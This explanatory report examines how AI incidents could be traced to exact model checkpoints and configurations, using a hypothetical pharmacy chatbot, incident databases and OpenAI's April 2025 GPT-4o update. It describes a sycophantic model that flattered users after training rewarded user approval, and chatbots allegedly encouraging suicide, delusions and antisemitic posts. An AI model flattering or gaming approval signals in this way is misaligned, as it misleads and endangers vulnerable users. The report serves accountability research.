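# Deployment records that link AI incidents to exact model versions and configurations

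## What has to be identified when an AI system causes harm

A deployment record is a dated, lasting log of which versions of its AI systems a company ran, with what instructions and settings, and for what share of its traffic. It is meant to let people trace a harm back to its cause. Someone who complains about a chatbot usually knows the product's name and perhaps the date, but these may not identify the system involved. The company may have changed the system it offers under that name the week before, or run two different systems under the name on the same afternoon.

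### One request, from question to reply

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot called Robin on its website. Robin uses a language model that the chain rents from an AI company under the name Harbor 3. A father types that his daughter is four, weighs 16 kilos and has a fever, and some messages later he asks how much of a certain syrup to give her. Robin replies 10 millilitres, but the right dose is 5. He gives her the 10 millilitres, and she ends up in hospital.

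His message went first to the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, keeps the conversation's history and calls tools. Robin's harness starts the input with the system prompt, standing instructions that the chain wrote and the customer never sees ("you are a pharmacy assistant, keep answers short"), and puts the history under it. The harness may trim a long conversation. If this removes the line with the girl's weight, the model will answer a different question from the one her father asked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this layer "scaffolding" and gives a similar example, a coding agent that misses a bug because it never receives all of the error messages.

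The state of the system's tools also has to be identified, because it can affect the answers even when the model is unchanged. Robin can search the chain's product leaflets, but the leaflets may be out of date or the search may be down. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that gives generic advice whenever it cannot reach the order history.

Filters check the text going into and out of a model and block what looks dangerous. They can also affect which model answers. In 2026, OpenAI tightened the cybersecurity filters around its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Because these filters also stop some harmless requests, OpenAI lets users retry on a less capable model. A router can also switch models automatically. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company has sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one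 the user had picked. Since March 2026, it has also moved paying users to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini when they use up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The text then reaches the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. One exact set of weights is called a checkpoint. Even a little further training produces a different checkpoint, whatever the company calls it.

How the company runs the checkpoint also matters. It can store the weights with fewer digits to save memory (quantization) or move them to different chips. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) lists both among the changes that can alter a service's output, along with updates to the low-level code that does the arithmetic. The effects are often slight, but they can decide between two answers that are nearly tied.

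Then there is chance. The model produces a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and the software normally draws one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing $i$ is

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two candidates remain for the dose, "5" with a score of 2 and "10", an overdose, with a score of 0. With the same checkpoint and input, the software picks the overdose about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and a little under 2% of the time at 0.5. For some models, the customer does not control this setting. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, so a pharmacy that built on it would have no temperature setting of its own to record.

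The last setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate reasoning a model produces before it answers. In January 2026, OpenAI cut the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT and by mistake also cut the "Extended" option, which it restored on February 4. Published test results depend on this setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs its safety tests at the lowest effort, where the vast majority of use takes place, and its capability tests at the highest. The setting is easily missing from a customer's records because, when the customer's software leaves the field blank, the provider applies a default that the customer's log doesn't show.

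The configuration consists of the checkpoint, system prompt, harness, filters, tools and serving settings (hardware, precision, routing, sampling values and reasoning effort). In Robin's case, the pharmacy knows the system prompt, the harness and the state of the leaflet search, and the AI company knows the rest. Neither can work out alone what produced the 10. Even when the whole configuration is known, the same request may produce different replies.

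### Three things people call a "version"

One identifier is the product name, such as Robin or ChatGPT, often with a model name beside it. Neither name identifies a specific checkpoint. In August 2026, OpenAI changed how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in ChatGPT but kept the model's name, announcing the change as *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*.

Another is the identifier that a customer's software sends through the provider's API, the interface through which programs request replies. Some identifiers are snapshots, which the provider promises to keep fixed and which traditionally have a date in the name. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at a newer model. Google, for instance, changes the model behind `gemini-flash-latest` with each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's changelog lists moves of its `chat-latest` alias to a new model on June 24, August 6, October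 7 and November 24, 2026. A pharmacy that logged only `chat-latest` would need the date and OpenAI's history of the alias to find out which model it had used.

The third thing to identify is the checkpoint itself. Customers of a closed model never see it, so the most specific record of it they can keep is a snapshot identifier.

An identifier's format doesn't reliably show whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can move to a newer one. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is a snapshot, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest snapshot of that model. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it looks like an alias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only `gpt-6-astra` under a heading that covers both snapshots and aliases, and doesn't indicate which it is. OpenAI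 also calls `chat-latest` a snapshot while telling customers that the underlying model will change regularly.

A model's behaviour can change even when its identifier refers to a fixed snapshot. Anthropic promises not to update the weights behind an identifier, but warns that the router, safety filters and sampling logic can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Changes outside the weights can also have larger effects. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to run their tests again. The model identifiers stayed the same. Anyone comparing an image-related harm from before that date with one from after it would need to know about the fix.

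Drift is a change over time in what a service returns for the same kinds of input, whatever the cause. Chauvin and colleagues define it precisely by comparing distributions. If $P$ is the distribution of a service's replies at one time and $Q$ is the distribution at another, the service has stayed the same only if $P = Q$ for every prompt. One strange reply therefore does not establish drift, since it may be a rare draw from an unchanged distribution. Someone who detects drift from outside the service learns that something changed, but not which layer changed.

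### Two customers on the same day

The date of an incident may not identify the configuration involved, because companies often don't move everyone to a new one at once. In a staged rollout, the company switches a small share of users first, watches for problems, and then switches the rest over hours or weeks. In an A/B test, it splits users at random between two configurations to see which does better, and may discard the new one afterwards. OpenAI's *Catatan rilis*, its Indonesian-language release notes, has an example from October 2026. GPT-6.1 Terra was to reach accounts gradually, and some subscribers might see it at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

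Suppose the AI company was sending a tenth of Harbor 3's traffic to a new checkpoint on the day the father wrote. A neighbour who asked the same question would most likely have reached the old checkpoint and read "5 millilitres". An investigator who tried Robin the next morning would most likely see the same answer, and she might well conclude that the father had misread the screen. If the company then abandoned the rollout, nobody could reach the faulty checkpoint through Robin. To identify it, she would need a log of which configuration handled each request, or at least of which accounts were in which rollout group.

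### What counts as an incident

Organisations that record AI harms disagree about what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive that editors build from press reports and other documents, includes near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system "is implicated". Under this definition, a system is implicated if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it, even if the system was not the main cause.

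The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm occurs. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" is a hazard.

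The girl's hospitalization is an incident under both definitions. If a pharmacist had overheard the father at the counter and stopped him, the AI Incident Database would still count the event as an incident, because someone outside the system prevented the harm, while the OECD would class it as a hazard. If Robin's own output filter had caught the 10 before it reached the screen, the database would usually leave the event out, because a safeguard had worked as designed.

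Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find the same split across the field. Most policy definitions are tied to harm that has happened, and laws add narrower categories. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The broader definition seems more useful for tracing causes. Both fathers received the same bad answer from the same configuration, and their outcomes differed only because a pharmacist overheard one of them.

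### The two questions a record should answer

To find out what produced a given output, an investigator first needs the time, some way to identify the request or account, and a log that links these to a configuration. Since the pharmacy and the AI company each hold part of this information, their logs have to share a key, such as a request number.

The second thing to identify is whether a configuration is more harmful than the one before it. This requires knowing each configuration's exposure, meaning how much it was used, as well as which incidents were traced to it. Suppose the old Harbor 3 checkpoint led to 30 reported overdoses in 6 million conversations, and the new one led to 18 in 1.2 million. The number of reported overdoses fell, but the rate tripled from 5 per million conversations to 15.

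The comparison also depends on the unit of exposure. Suppose the chain had sent the new checkpoint first to its app for parents, who ask about doses far more often than other customers do. Suppose also that the 6 million old conversations contained 300,000 questions about doses, and the 1.2 million new ones contained 180,000. Both checkpoints would then have one reported overdose per 10,000 dosing questions. The rate per conversation would have tripled because the new checkpoint received a higher proportion of dosing questions. That rate would make the new checkpoint look more dangerous than the old one, although the raw number of reports would make it look safer.

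The numerator of an incident rate is also hard to measure. People report only some harms, and the OECD, whose monitor relies on news articles, acknowledges that its entries are probably a subset of what happens. Heavy press coverage can increase reports even when the chatbot hasn't changed. Sidhu and colleagues also describe an open problem in counting, which is whether a failure that recurs across many people is one incident or many. A database could record 18 overdoses from one faulty checkpoint as one incident or as 18. Comparing the rates of two configurations is fair only if people report harms and editors count incidents in the same way for both.

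A/B tests help with much of this. Because the company assigns users at random, the two groups should ask about doses equally often and be equally exposed to press coverage. A/B testing makes the father's case hard to trace, but it is also about the best way to find out whether the new checkpoint is worse, as long as the company keeps a record of who was in each group.

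## What incident databases, model cards and changelogs record

An investigator who works for neither the pharmacy nor the AI company can consult three kinds of public record. Incident databases record harms, model cards describe a model at about the time of its release, and changelogs list what the company has changed since. She would need all three and would have trouble connecting them.

### Where the databases get their entries

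The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Its founder, Sean McGregor, wanted AI developers to have a shared archive of past failures to learn from, as aviation already did. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) describes companies repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. Anyone can submit a report, and an editor then decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. Most reports are news articles, though editors prefer court filings or regulators' notices when they can get them.

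The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). It held far fewer incidents, because a famous incident can have dozens of reports. Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incidents from May through July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. A later page of the database lists an Incident 1783. The database's growth is only partly due to an increase in harm. TIME reported more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024, but attributed some of the rise to greater media attention.

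The OECD's monitor is larger and mostly automatic. It takes its articles from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then writes a summary and labels the harm. In early December 2026 the OECD listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, but that total includes some events more than once. For example, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His death appears in at least two entries, *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) and *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026).

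AIAAIC, an independent repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, also relies mostly on the press. *Why We Need to Know More*, a 2022 comparison, lists its fields at the time, including description, country, sector, operator and year. A year is far too coarse to identify a model version, because OpenAI moved its `chat-latest` alias to a new model four times between June and November 2026.

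The AI Incident Database records the exact day of each incident where it can. Its incident form has eight fields: title, date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, implicated systems and an optional editor's note. It has no field for the version, system prompt or settings. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to enter the product or model under "implicated systems" if they know it, along with a general class such as "chatbots". The database accepts an incident even if nobody knows the exact model. Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers that products can change substantially under one brand name, so a system from 2022 may not be technically identical to one with the same name in 2026. Products can also change over much shorter periods, as a company can change a chatbot twice in a month.

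The database also classifies incidents using taxonomies, or sets of standard labels. One from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has 70 criteria covering the harm, the sector, the place and the AI system. Another, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts risks into domains and records whether the harm arose before or after deployment. The "after deployment" label covers every configuration that a company has served to the public.

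Goals, Methods and Failures is the taxonomy that comes closest to addressing cause. Annotators use its 18 criteria to classify what a system was for, what technology it used and why it failed. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, call producing these annotations "time consuming and speculative". That seems unavoidable when annotators have only news articles to work from.

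### Four chatbot cases

The AI Incident Database's entry on the Raine case, *Incident 1192* (2025), names the systems as "GPT-4o" and "ChatGPT". The editor's note adds that Raine reportedly began using ChatGPT in late 2024, and that his family's lawsuit documents conversations about suicide from January 2025 until shortly before his death on April 11. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT more than once over those months, so "GPT-4o" covers several checkpoints. An attached *Wall Street Journal* article reports an allegation that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before Raine died. If true, this could be the most important fact in the record for establishing the cause, but a search of the database's fields won't find it because it is in the article's text.

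The OECD's entry on the lawsuit is less consistent. Its software labels each article separately, and it lists the system as GPT-4o for one article and as GPT-4, an older model, for another.

Austin Gordon, a man in Colorado, died in November 2025, nearly seven months after Raine. His mother's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT romanticized suicide over months of intimate conversations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1387* again lists GPT-4o and ChatGPT, with the general classes "chatbots" and "large language models". The headline of its one attached article refers to OpenAI having "brought back" GPT-4o, so Gordon may have talked to a different checkpoint than Raine did, but neither entry has enough information to tell. The editors list the two cases as similar, and anyone counting incidents by model would count both under GPT-4o.

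In the third case, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 and died by suicide on October 2. A lawsuit alleges that Gemini reinforced his delusions. Google disputes the claims and says that Gemini referred him to crisis resources. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1431* (2026) is the most specific of the four because it names both the model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the voice interface (Gemini Live), but it has no snapshot identifier, system prompt or settings.

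In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1146*, has the most press coverage of the entries discussed here, with 34 reports attached, but is the least specific. It names the systems only as "Grok" and "X (Twitter)", although much of the configuration was public. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, and Willison (2025) quotes the company naming the lines it held responsible.

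The OECD's software also grouped the events of this episode differently. The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025) gathers articles from July 6 to July 9. Some are about the Hitler posts, and others are about Grok blaming Donald Trump for deaths in the Texas floods, answering questions about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk, or misidentifying a film clip. The software classified some articles as describing an incident, at least one as a hazard, and others as background. The entry has fields for the harm, severity, industry and the system's task, but none that separates posts written under the old instructions from posts written under the new ones.

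### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD has also designed a form for reporting incidents directly, and this one does include a field for the version. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) began with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 to fill gaps. Criterion 8 is "Name and version of the AI system(s)/product(s)".

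The standard requires only seven of its 29 fields: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. A report could meet the standard without naming the system or giving the date, although the description would probably include both.

Most of the other criteria classify the harm and its setting, such as the people affected, the industry and any effect on human rights. A few could help identify a configuration or its exposure. All of these are optional too. The last column shows what a report about Robin might contain.

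| Criterion | Form of answer | In Robin's case |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Date of first known occurrence | Date | The day of the overdose |
| 8. Name and version | Free text | "Robin" from the father, "Harbor 3" from the pharmacy |
| 20. Breadth of deployment | Choice, from pilot project to widespread | "Broad", for a national chain |
| 22. Link to the AI model | Short answer | "Gave twice the correct dose" |
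| 24. Link to the interaction of several AI systems | Short answer | Blank, unless someone knew of a router |
| 28. Steps to reproduce the incident | Free text | The father's messages |

Criterion 8 does not define what counts as a version, so the pharmacy could validly enter a snapshot identifier, an alias or "the new one". Criterion 20 comes closest to measuring exposure, but the old Harbor 3 checkpoint with 6 million conversations and the new one with 1.2 million would both count as "broad". No criterion covers the system prompt, the tools or the serving settings, though somebody could record them under criterion 28. That criterion may be the most valuable to an investigator because it could hold the exact input.

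The OECD intended to open its monitor to submissions in this format and to label news stories with the same criteria. Perset and colleagues allowed other organisations to make more of the criteria mandatory. A regulator could therefore require criterion 8 without creating a new form, though it would still have to define "version".

### Variants and matching

The AI Incident Database has a category, the variant, that might group harms by configuration. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) defined a variant as a further incident with the same causes as a known one, similar harms and "the same intelligent systems". They expected generative AI to cause incidents faster than editors could write them up, so variants were a way to file repeated failures under the first incident. A variant needs no press coverage. McGregor and colleagues hoped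 to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use in safety tests.

The phrase "the same intelligent systems" is a weak point because the database identifies systems by name, so in practice it treats incidents with the same system name as involving the same system. Suppose two families report overdoses from Robin, one caused by the old Harbor 3 checkpoint and one by the new. An editor could reasonably file the second as a variant of the first, and the database would then show one recurring fault where there may be two. Editors could also miss a shared fault. If another chain's chatbot, Wren, runs on the same faulty checkpoint, an editor who knows only the chatbots' names has no reason to connect them.

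Atherton and McGregor recognize part of this problem. They advise editors to use a looser link, "related incident", if the system in either case is unknown or the mechanisms differ substantially. But the editor in the Robin example does know the system, in as much detail as the database records. Variants could help with replay, since testers need a collection of harmful inputs, but they can't establish which configuration first received those inputs.

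The database's work on matching, published in August 2026, aims to warn a company about past incidents that resemble what it plans to do. Trustible, which sells AI governance software, uses a language model to write a short statement of purpose for each incident, as somebody might have written it before deployment. It writes a similar statement for each of a customer's planned uses. The software converts the statements into numerical representations of their meaning and looks for those that are close together. A pharmacy planning a chatbot for questions about medicines could find an incident in which a rival's chatbot caused an overdose, even if the two chatbots run on unrelated models.

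Kornilova and colleagues chose this method because they consider matching by tool or vendor name the least reliable approach. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, most of which don't matter to a given company, and a relevant incident may involve a different model. They conclude that the best unit of comparison is "intended use, not tech stack".

This seems right for warning a pharmacy about dosing errors, but it removes the information an investigator needs to trace a harm, since two checkpoints serving the same purpose get the same statement. Their argument is also about names. A name like "GPT-4o" is a poor key partly because it covers so much, but that doesn't mean an exact configuration would be. Still, one of their points applies to any record of versions. A flaw in ordinary software is in the code whether or not anyone runs it, whereas a language model may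 do harm only in certain uses, so a list of bad checkpoints would miss a lot unless it also recorded what people were using them for.

### What a model card fixes

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document to accompany a trained model. Its first section would give the model's date and version and explain how it differed from earlier versions. One reason was to let people connect known bugs to the right version, an idea that predates most of the chatbots in the incident databases.

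The system cards that AI companies publish today are usually much longer than early model cards and cover the safeguards around a model as well as the model itself. A card records the model's name, a publication date and test results. The results come from a checkpoint the company had at the time, which is sometimes slightly earlier than the one it released. If a card identifies the model only by name, outsiders can't use it to check whether a later checkpoint is the one the company tested.

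GPT-4o, for example, appears in two of the four cases. OpenAI published its system card in August 2024, some months before Raine reportedly began using the model and more than a year before Gordon died. The card can't describe updates made after it was published, so a reader who wanted to know how the GPT-4o of March 2025 handled conversations about suicide would find only how an earlier version did.

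A company can reduce the gap by publishing supplements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for example, links test results to a reasoning effort setting as well as a model name. But a supplement can't cover later changes or the system prompts and tools that customers such as the pharmacy add.

### What changelogs add

A changelog is the only one of the three records that a company keeps updating after release. OpenAI's changelog for developers has dated entries for new models, redirected aliases and repairs such as the image-encoding fix of September 2026. OpenAI also publishes separate release notes for ChatGPT, which sometimes record changes to a model's configuration, such as the cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time.

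Anthropic relies more on the identifier. A customer who logged `claude-sonnet-4-6` knows which weights were involved without consulting a history of aliases, but can't tell from the identifier when Anthropic changed the software around those weights. In 2024, Anthropic began publishing dated copies of the system prompts for its Claude apps. These help people who use the apps find out which system prompt was in effect, but they don't help with a product like Robin, whose system prompt belongs to the pharmacy.

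OpenAI's dated entries are better for detecting that something changed, and Anthropic's fixed identifiers are better for ruling out a change in the weights, but neither gives an outsider the whole configuration. Both depend on the company judging a change worth mentioning. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its notes on one GPT-4o update had contained too little information. Notes about gradual rollouts also rarely give the share of users who had the new configuration on each day, so outsiders lack the denominator for an incident rate.

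Outside assessments of transparency don't quite measure whether an incident can be traced to an exact model version. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI developers on what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, had separate indicators for a versioning protocol, a change log and a policy on retiring models, but a developer could satisfy all three without letting anyone find out which model had answered a particular request. The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition to about 40 in 2025, although the researchers had also revised the indicators.

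### Trying to join the three

Suppose the investigator wants to identify the system Raine was using on a particular evening in March 2025. The incident database lists "GPT-4o", "ChatGPT" and a range of dates. She can use the model's name to find the system card, which describes the model as it was the previous summer, and she can check ChatGPT's release notes for the last update before that evening. That update would identify the system unless OpenAI left an update out of the notes or was partway through a rollout that evening, in which case she would have at least two candidates and no way to choose between them.

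Someone investigating a Grok incident wouldn't know which model card to look for, because the incident database doesn't name the model involved.

Incident databases, model cards and changelogs are difficult to link because no identifier appears in all three. The AI Incident Database numbers its incidents and links them to systems by product name. A model card uses the model's public name. A developer changelog uses dates and API identifiers, which people who use a chatbot through an app or a pharmacy's website normally don't see.

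There has been more progress in connecting the incident databases to one another. McGregor, Paeth and Lam described plans in 2022 for an incident identifier that several databases could share, and the OECD's entries now have a heading for the same event "in other databases". This should help with duplicates, such as the two entries on Raine, and with comparing what each database records. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds that the databases are difficult to combine because their structure and detail differ so much. But a shared identifier only connects descriptions of the same event, so it won't supply the checkpoint if none of them includes it.

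### What reporters never learn

It would be unfair to blame the databases for most of this. McGregor set out to give the industry a record of its past failures, and "a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide" belongs in that record whichever checkpoint was involved. Editors also can't record what their sources don't contain. Atherton and McGregor tell them to leave out a name the evidence doesn't support, and not to guess the developer based on something like market share. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) still acknowledges that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing a recurrence as its metadata.

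Companies have the missing information, but they also have a reason not to record it alongside a harm. McGregor points out that a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to obtain a detailed account of what went wrong, and that a court can order a company to hand it over. Many companies therefore collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. Most of the company-run databases that McGregor hoped would share data with his own have not appeared.

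Litigation may make companies more reluctant to keep records of harm, but it is also one of the few ways an outsider can force companies to make configuration details public. The entries on Gordon and Gavalas draw on their families' complaints.

Adding a model version field to the AI Incident Database could still be useful even though it would probably stay blank in most entries. A reporter can often learn the date and time of a conversation, whether it took place in an app or on another company's website, and what model name was on the screen. A provider with good logs could use those details to work out much of the rest. Sometimes, as with Grok, the relevant instructions are already public, but an editor can record them only in a 500-character description or an optional note.

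## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind the name "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT, and four days later it began restoring the previous version. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI then explained the episode in unusual detail, so outsiders can work out roughly which configurations ran under that name and when.

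### Six days under one name

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem with the model's behavior was clear. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

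The wording of the two system prompts is public only because somebody extracted them from ChatGPT. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes an instruction to "match the user's vibe" from the old prompt and one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" from the new one. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt. The company later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a stopgap until it restored the old weights.

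*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI staff called the April weights HH and the late-March weights they replaced GG.

| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Late March to April 24 | GG for most users | Old |
| April 24 to 25 (rollout) | GG for some, HH for others | Old |
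| April 25 to late on April 27 | HH | Old |
| Late on April 27 to April 28 | HH | New |
| April 28 to 29 (rollback) | HH for some, GG for others | New with HH, unknown with GG |
| From about April 29 | GG | Unknown, and changed on May 12 |

The unknowns in the last two rows matter because OpenAI may have kept the new prompt after the rollback. If it did, users got a combination of weights and prompt that hadn't existed before, and "the previous version" meant only the previous weights. The May 12 change was meant to make ChatGPT call its image tool when a user wanted a picture.

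The first row also has an exception. A few users talked to HH before April 24 because OpenAI included it in pre-rollout A/B tests of a handful of candidates. OpenAI hasn't published who they were or when they used it.

### What changed in training

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between the model's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024 and May 2, 2025. These may include HH. Each update involved new post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on large amounts of text into an assistant, so each produced at least one new checkpoint. In post-training, OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal replies. It then has the model write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

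For HH, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and give it more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If $w$ is the share of the total reward that comes from thumbs, the totals are

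$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.8 - 0.3w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

Training favours honesty when $w$ is below one third and flattery when it is above. Two changes that each raised $w$ by a fifth would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would push it above one third. OpenAI hasn't published the real weightings, and its system had more than two signals.

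### Why the tests missed it

Although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, none of its pre-release tests measured it. The results of its automated tests generally looked good. Its A/B tests measured things like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies and how much people used ChatGPT. Users who got HH seemed to like it and, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back each day.

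The A/B tests were weak evidence of safety because they relied partly on the same kind of user approval that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering users would do well on a test that counted them.

When OpenAI tested HH by hand, some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

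### What the public heard

OpenAI's release note for April 25 begins with changes to when GPT-4o saved memories and how well it solved science and mathematics problems. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes hadn't included enough information about the changes. It promised to communicate even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It didn't promise to publish an identifier for each checkpoint, and neither the April 25 note nor the note on the reversal includes one.

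Outside developers couldn't easily check the update. At release, it was available only in ChatGPT, not through the API, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

GG is also a poor baseline for judging HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. Comparing harms before, during and after the last week of April would therefore mean comparing a very sycophantic model with one that was probably somewhat sycophantic too, so finding little difference wouldn't show that either was harmless.

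### The lawsuits

By December 1, 2026, a San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, describes the coordinated cases in its *Case Update* as arising from OpenAI's "GPT-4o product". One of the 33 concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the total is not a count of GPT-4o cases. Nine states have also sued on broader grounds. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints from eight of them that include the sycophancy of some OpenAI models.

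San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the first 12 cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued for this partly on the ground that the cases involved the "same AI product (and even version)". OpenAI supported coordination, and Adam Raine's father opposed it.

The lawyers' statement is reasonable if "version" means the model name, which is probably all they needed. If "version" means the checkpoint, the statement isn't true even for Raine's case alone, because OpenAI released GG partway through his months of conversations. He died 13 days before the HH rollout began.

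### Two complaints and their dates

Tech Justice Law's complaint, *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide on July 2, 2025. Her conversations with ChatGPT began in November 2023 on an older model, and the complaint identifies the later one only as "GPT-4o". Her mother's lawyers describe updates in November 2024, January 2025 and April 2025, and allege that more followed through July. To illustrate how servile the model had become by the end of April, they quote a reply from April 21. The reply predates the rollout by three days, so it most likely came from GG, unless Carrier was in one of the A/B tests. The most serious exchanges they quote are from June 1 to July 2, more than a month after OpenAI withdrew HH.

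Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* also names only "GPT-4o". Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, came to believe that he was Jesus Christ and attempted suicide on March 28, 2025, nearly four weeks before the rollout. His lawyers nevertheless quote OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company admitted that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" after the April update. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates would support their case better, but it may not cover all of Lines's conversations. The replies they quote run through March, so some may have come from GG and others from the version before it.

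Lines's lawyers also quote a reply from October 30, 2025, in which ChatGPT declined to play a divine being. They attribute the reply to GPT-4o and treat it as proof that OpenAI could have made the model safer all along. But OpenAI had announced on October 3 that it would send conversations showing acute distress to GPT-5 Instant when users had selected a model like GPT-4o. If OpenAI rerouted this conversation, the reply came from GPT-5 Instant and is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could have made GPT-4o safer.

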